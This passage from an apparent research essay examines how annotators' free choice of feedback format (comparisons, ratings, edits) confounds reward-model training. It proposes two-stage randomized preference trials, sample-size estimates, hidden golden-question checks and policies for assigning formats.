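In most of these experiments, researchers or software decided which format to use and when. If annotators choose the format, their choices depend on what they are judging and who they are, so the reward model can fit differences between items or between annotators as if they were effects of the format.

With two of the rival methods, Mehta and Losey's participants could have corrected part of the robot's movement instead of demonstrating all of it. They kept giving full demonstrations because the robot was still far from doing the task after two demonstrations. If people generally demonstrate after bad attempts and correct good ones, a developer can't compare the two formats fairly from the data afterwards.

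The same thing could happen with summaries. Suppose judges are right about 90% of easy summaries and 60% of hard ones, whichever format they use. If 80% of their ratings are of easy summaries and 80% of their comparisons are of hard ones, ratings will be 84% accurate and comparisons 66%. The formats are equally good, but a developer who estimates β from these figures will trust ratings too much and comparisons too little. The developer could correct for difficulty, but only if people judge some summaries in both formats.

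Differences between people cause a similar problem. Suppose people who edit for a living choose to edit, and they like shorter summaries than others do. Their edits will favor brevity, and the reward model can't separate a general preference for short summaries from one that only the editors have. If the editors are also very consistent, a correct estimate of β will give their edits, and therefore their taste, more influence.

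Ratings are also hard to interpret. A judge who gives mostly two stars may be strict, or she may have chosen to rate only bad summaries. Her standards may also change as she works, as happened with some people who taught the cup-and-ball robot. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a model of human feedback has to allow for differences between people, situations and moments. They list as an open question how to choose a feedback type for an individual user.

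Free choice of format also undermines the multiplication of probabilities, which is valid only if each response depends only on the reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that the choice of format can be informative. In one of their simulations, a person could either push a robot onto another path or switch it off. When every alternative path led through lava, switching it off was the sensible choice, and software that considered the unused option assigned a higher probability to lava being bad.

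But this works only if people choose formats for such reasons. When the simulated person picked a format at random and the software treated the choice as reasoned, it learned the wrong goals. A judge who gives a summary one star instead of editing it may think it is too bad to fix, or she may just want to avoid the work, as perhaps happened with demonstrations in the minigolf study. It seems safer not to infer anything from the format that ordinary annotators didn't use.

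### Remedies and their costs

A developer can have everyone judge some of the same items, called anchor items. Without them, a person's comparisons reveal only β multiplied by the gap, so someone with a β of 2 who judges a gap of 1 gives the same answers, on average, as someone with a β of 1 who judges a gap of 2. But if two people judge the same pairs and one picks the better output 88% of the time and the other 62%, the difference must come from the people. If they agree about what makes an output good, the first person's β is about four times the second's. With ratings, anchor items would also show which judges are strict.

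Estimating β this way takes a lot of repeated work. Even if the developer knew that every anchor pair had a gap of exactly 1, the plausible range after 50 comparisons would run from about 0 to 1.1 for a true β of 0.5, and from about 1.1 to 2.9 for a true β of 2. After 200 comparisons, the ranges would narrow to about 0.2 to 0.8 and 1.6 to 2.4. If other formats needed as many judgements, an annotator who used four formats would have to make 800 just to show how reliable she was. Ghosal and colleagues managed with 20 pieces of feedback, but a single demonstration contains many moves. A rough estimate is also enough when formats differ greatly, and in one of their simulations β was 100 times higher for comparisons than for demonstrations.

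Estimating a separate β for every person and format would prevent one careless annotator from lowering the weight of everyone's edits. To do this with less data, a developer can start each person's estimate at the format's average and move it only as evidence about her accumulates. But this hides the differences that the matching claim is about, because an annotator who is unusually good at editing will look average until she has edited a great deal. A single β for each person and format also can't represent someone who reliably notices clumsy sentences but misses reversed debts.

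The developer can also require some overlap, for example by having annotators do a tenth of their work in a format they didn't choose, on randomly selected items. This breaks the link between the format, the person and the difficulty of the item. Annotators who judge the same summary twice may remember their first answer, so the two judgements should be some time apart.

Even modest overlap could erase most of the gain from free choice. In the earlier example with a fit of 4 points, people were right 74% of the time in their preferred format and 66% in the other, and would have been right 73% of the time if everyone had used comparisons. If annotators do a tenth of their work in the other format, their average falls to 73.2%, which cuts the gain over comparisons from 1 point to 0.2.

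## How could the claim be tested, and how should formats be assigned until it is?

Randomly assigning the format for some of the annotators' work reduces the benefit of free choice but produces the data needed to test the matching claim. Medical researchers have a trial design based on this idea, because patients usually know which treatment they are getting and may do worse if they wanted the other one. *Taking a chance*, a paper on such designs, describes a weight-loss trial in which preferences affected cholesterol, glucose and insulin levels as well as weight.

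### A trial with two coin tosses

Rücker proposed the design in 1989. Patients are randomly assigned either to choose their treatment or to have it chosen at random (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017, *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*). In *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) added a step in which everyone states a preference before the first random assignment.

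In a trial of feedback formats, people would first try comparisons and ratings on a few practice summaries and say which they preferred. They should be allowed to say "neither". In a trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding that Walter and colleagues reanalysed, 69% of the women who were offered a choice had no preference. A coin toss would then decide whether each person chose a format or was assigned one, and a second toss would decide which format each person in the assigned group used.

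The table shows what each comparison measures, using the earlier example in which matching adds or subtracts 2 points and choosing has no effect of its own.

| Effect | What to compare | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Everyone assigned comparisons, and everyone assigned ratings | 73 − 67 = 6 points |
| Matching | People assigned the format they prefer, and people assigned the other one | 4 points |
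| Choice | People who chose a format, and people who preferred it and were assigned it | 0 points |

Measuring the choice effect requires a separate group because, as *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* points out, researchers can't randomly assign someone a treatment and also have her choose it "without lying".

It is also the hardest of the three to measure cleanly. Knox and colleagues asked 3,023 American adults which of four television programmes they would watch, and later let half of them choose one. About 87% chose the kind of programme they had named. The rest had changed their minds or never meant it, and nobody can identify such people in the assigned group. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving everyone in the choice group the format they named at the start and telling them it was their choice. This would test whether people do better when their choice is respected,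 but not whether choosing at the last minute helps.

People might also misstate their preferences. Kido (2023), in *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, notes that people have no reason to answer truthfully if their answer doesn't affect which format they get. Kido's solution is to make the truthful answer the best one, for instance by giving people a 60% chance of getting the format they name. This would make the four groups slightly unequal in size, but the trial would need only about 4% more people. All formats should also pay the same for the same time, or people will name whichever pays best.

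### Calculating the matching effect

The matching contrast uses the average scores of the four groups of people who were assigned a format:

half of [(prefers A, gets A) + (prefers B, gets B) − (prefers A, gets B) − (prefers B, gets A)]

If A is comparisons and B is ratings, the example gives half of (75 + 69 − 65 − 71), which is 4 points. Each format appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the format effect cancels. Each group of people also appears once with each sign, so it doesn't matter if people who like comparisons are better judges in general.

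The contrast here is positive but smaller than the 6-point gap between the formats, so people who prefer ratings still do better with comparisons. A positive contrast therefore doesn't by itself mean there is a crossover interaction.

The television experiment shows the same pattern in real data. People in the assigned group rated a political programme from their own side or the other side, on an index from 0 to 1. Those who had asked for their own side gave it 0.67 and the other side 0.38. Those who had asked for the other side gave it 0.54 and their own side 0.59. The contrast between programmes people had asked for and those they hadn't is 0.12, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large even though both groups rated their own side higher. The ratings measure opinions of programmes rather than performance, so they don't suggest that matching improves feedback.

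Asking everyone for a preference at the start also prevents a serious error. In Rücker's original design, researchers don't know what people in the assigned group prefer, so they have to infer how those with each preference scored. If people who chose comparisons average 75 and everyone assigned comparisons averages 73, then the half who would have preferred ratings must average 71. But this assumes that choosing has no effect on scores. If choosing adds 1 point, so that people who chose comparisons average 76 and people who chose ratings average 70, researchers would infer averages of 70 and 64 for the mismatched groups and calculate a matching contrast of 6 points instead of 4.

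*A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* (Chen and Wang, 2023) found six such trials in mental health and addiction. Estimates of the preference effect ranged from 0.04 to 0.57 standard deviations, with a median of 0.21 over seven outcomes. These estimates call for caution because all six trials used the version of the design in which researchers have to infer the mismatched groups, so any benefit of choosing would inflate them. Many of the outcomes were also patients' reports of their own symptoms, which may reflect how pleased they were with their treatment.

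### How many people would it take?

An effect of 0.25 standard deviations is a reasonable target, given the medical results. If each of the four groups has n people and scores have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a variance of σ²/n. The four variances add up to 4σ²/n, and halving the contrast divides its variance by four, which gives σ²/n. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, n must be (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25², or about 126, so the assigned group needs about 504 people.

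Adding a choice group of about 250 people would let the trial detect a choice effect of the same size, by comparing that group with the 252 people assigned the format they prefer. This brings the total to about 750. With Rücker's original design, detecting the same matching effect would take about 2,000 people, even if everyone had a preference and each format was equally popular. Asking people at the start which format they prefer therefore saves a lot of money.

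The test needs more people when preferences are unequal. If only a fifth of people prefer ratings, the assigned group has to grow from about 504 to 785, because the two groups who prefer ratings are small.

Testing each person on more items reduces the number of people needed. Suppose people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 7 points and each person judges 10 test items, getting about 70% right. With so few items, luck raises the standard deviation of measured accuracy to about 16 points, so a 4-point contrast is 0.25 standard deviations. With 50 items each, the standard deviation falls to about 9.5 points, and the assigned group needs only about 180 people.

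Either trial could show that matching exists, but probably not whether people who prefer ratings should use them. That depends on the difference between 71 and 69. Detecting it would take about 1,000 people in each of those two groups with 10 items per person, or about 360 in each with 50 items per person. Researchers who want to know which format to give people should plan for these larger samples.

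The test would need far fewer people if everyone used both formats. Each person would then contribute to two of the four averages, and differences in general ability would cancel out. Even if scores in the two formats were uncorrelated, 252 people would be enough instead of 504. With a correlation of 0.5, 126 would be enough.

Using one format may change how people use the next. Someone who has just compared two summaries and noticed a reversed debt may look for reversed debts when she starts rating. She may also put less effort into ratings once she knows that comparisons were an option. Researchers can vary the order, use different summaries and separate the sessions by a few days, but they can't rule out such effects. They could reduce the risk by using only the first session for the main result and treating the second as supporting evidence, but that would give up most of the saving.

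### What to measure

The main outcome should be accuracy on hidden items with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these items should have clear answers and look like ordinary ones. They suggest using an existing reward model to find candidates. On most of the six data sets they tested, the model matched people's choices for more than 90% of the pairs it was most certain about.

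A trial of formats also needs harder items, because an item that almost everyone gets right in both formats can't reveal a difference between them. Researchers could take good summaries and add errors, some more subtle than others, such as swapping who owes whom or giving the wrong month.

Researchers would also have to score the formats in a comparable way. Someone who guesses will pick the better of two summaries half the time, but will almost never make the right edit by luck. With ratings, researchers could show the sound and faulty versions at different times and check whether the sound one got more stars, counting a tie as half a correct answer. If the scoring is still stricter for one format by a fixed number of points, that difference cancels out of the matching contrast but changes the apparent gap between the formats, and with it the answer to whether anyone should switch.

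Blind repeats, in which people judge some items again without being told, would show whether a format makes their judgments more consistent. Consistency should be a secondary outcome, because someone can make the same mistake every time.

All participants should work for the same amount of paid time, and researchers should report how many judgements each group makes, because a format that is slightly less accurate but twice as fast may be better. Researchers should also count the people who quit. In the trials that Chen and Wang reviewed, 18.3% of patients dropped out when they could choose and 28.7% when they could not. If people who dislike ratings leave when they are assigned ratings, the results from those who remain will understate the harm of mismatching.

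Finally, researchers should train separate reward models on the feedback from each of the four assigned groups and from the choice group, and test them all on the same new items. The correct answers for this test shouldn't come only from comparisons, because that would give the comparison format an advantage. A single model per group wouldn't show how much the results vary by chance, so with 126 people in a group, researchers could train nine models on 14 people each.

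### One format, free choice or a skill test?

Until someone runs such a trial, developers could give everyone the same format, let people choose, test each person's skill in both formats, or pick a format for each task.

A short skill test may predict a person's true advantage in one format over the other less accurately than her stated preference does, even though the test measures what the developer cares about. Scores on a short test are very noisy, and the developer needs the difference between two scores, which is noisier than either. The table shows how many items a person must judge in each format before the test becomes the better predictor. It assumes about 70% accuracy and gives results for two amounts of variation in people's true advantage.

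| Correlation between stated preference and true advantage | Items per format if the advantage varies a lot (SD of 8 points) | Items per format if it varies less (SD of 4 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 88 |

Almost any test is a better basis for assigning formats than preferences are if preferences predict feedback quality as weakly as they predicted learning among the Pennsylvania schoolchildren, where the correlation was 0.05. If the correlation is instead 0.5, as in the example with the 4-point contrast and a standard deviation of 8, a test has to be fairly long to do better than preferences.

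Better prediction doesn't guarantee better feedback, though. The next table describes a hypothetical population in which people are, on average, 6 points more accurate with comparisons than with ratings. This difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about 23% of people are truly more accurate with ratings.

| Policy | People who use ratings | Average accuracy |
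|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for everyone | 0% | 73.0% |
| Free choice | 50% | 72.0% |
| Whichever format the person scores higher in, 20 items each | 36% | 72.3% |
| Ratings only if the test predicts a benefit, 20 items each | 6% | 73.1% |
| Ratings only if the test predicts a benefit, 50 items each | 13% | 73.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of everyone's skill | 23% | 74.0% |

The developer should start by assuming that comparisons are better and move someone to ratings only if she gets about four more of the 20 test items right with them. Giving people whichever format they scored higher in does worse than having no test, because many people score higher with ratings only by luck. Free choice would also improve if developers followed only very strong preferences.

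Even when a developer uses the test well, it raises accuracy here by only 0.1 percentage points, and it takes each person as long as judging 40 items. Measured as right judgements minus wrong ones, the gain makes up for that time only after about 9,000 judgements per person.

The result is very different if the formats are equally good on average. With both at 70% accuracy, the 20-item test would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points, which would make up for the effort of testing after about 500 judgements. Free choice would gain 2 points without any testing if preferences were as informative as in the example, but only about 0.2 points if the correlation were 0.05. So a developer should first find out how large the average gap between the formats is, because differences between people hardly matter if it is large.

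### What is known about testing annotators

There is some evidence that tests can identify good annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues hid questions with known answers among the items that 90 paid annotators judged. Those who answered all the hidden questions correctly were more accurate on the other items than the rest. The difference was larger than the one between annotators who passed and those who failed a common attention check, an instruction to select a particular answer.

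This experiment supports testing people, but not assigning formats by test score, because nobody took the test in two formats. It shows that some annotators are more accurate than others, which is the person term in the earlier model of quality. A developer could use such a test to decide whom to hire, whichever format they use.

Testing is also harder when the items have no clear answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how many of an annotator's choices an expert would have to check to tell whether she was judging carefully. Three of the four data sets required roughly 100 to 500 checks, because many pairs were close calls on which careful people disagree. The fourth had clearer pairs and required far fewer. Having annotators repeat their own comparisons was more efficient than expert checking over a wide range of sample sizes, since it doesn't require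 the annotator and the expert to have the same taste.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how attentive ordinary chatbot users are, since they can't be asked to sit a test. The software shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model and records how often they pick the stronger model's answer. Someone who clicks at random will pick it about half the time. In the paper's experiments, removing feedback from users who seemed inattentive improved the trained model. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive, so developers should be wary of using this method to decide that a format doesn't suit someone.

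People can also respond strategically to being measured. Kido points out that stating a preference takes no effort, whereas raising a test score does. But lowering a score is easy, so an annotator who wants to use ratings could deliberately do badly on comparisons. Paying for correct answers would discourage this. *How Humans Help LLMs* suggests that pay should rise steadily with measured quality, because a bonus for reaching a fixed pass mark gives annotators a reason to do just enough to pass. In its model, checking four times as many items cuts the developer's loss to about a quarter when pay rises steadily, but only to about half when there is a pass mark.

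Liu, Shi and Sun describe a method that selects each prompt and its annotator together to learn as much as possible, and allows an annotator's reliability to vary with the type of prompt. A developer could extend this method to formats, but would need far more data to estimate each person's reliability for every combination of format and prompt type.

### Choosing a format for each task

Picking a format for each task avoids most of this work, because the developer only has to measure the average difference between formats. Under the same assumptions as before, a pilot in which 33 people judged 50 items in each format would have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap. The pilot would take 3,300 judgements, compared with 40,000 for giving the 20-item test to 1,000 annotators.

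This seems the best default until someone tests the matching claim properly. It relies on the format effect, which is much better supported than matching, and it works even if summaries and photographs need different formats. It can fail if the pilot's items or annotators are unusual, so developers should repeat the pilot when either changes.

Developers can still let someone try another format if she strongly dislikes the chosen one or does badly on the hidden items. She could keep the new format if her accuracy clearly improves. Developers can measure this over several weeks with the hidden items they already use for quality control, so they don't need a separate test. They can also offer an optional comment box alongside the main format.

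Developers with many annotators could run the trial as part of this work. After a short practice session, they would ask new annotators which format they prefer, and then assign formats at random for the first 50 hidden items. If 400 people joined and half preferred each format, each of the four combinations of preferred and assigned format would have about 100 people, more than enough to detect a 4-point matching contrast under the earlier assumptions.
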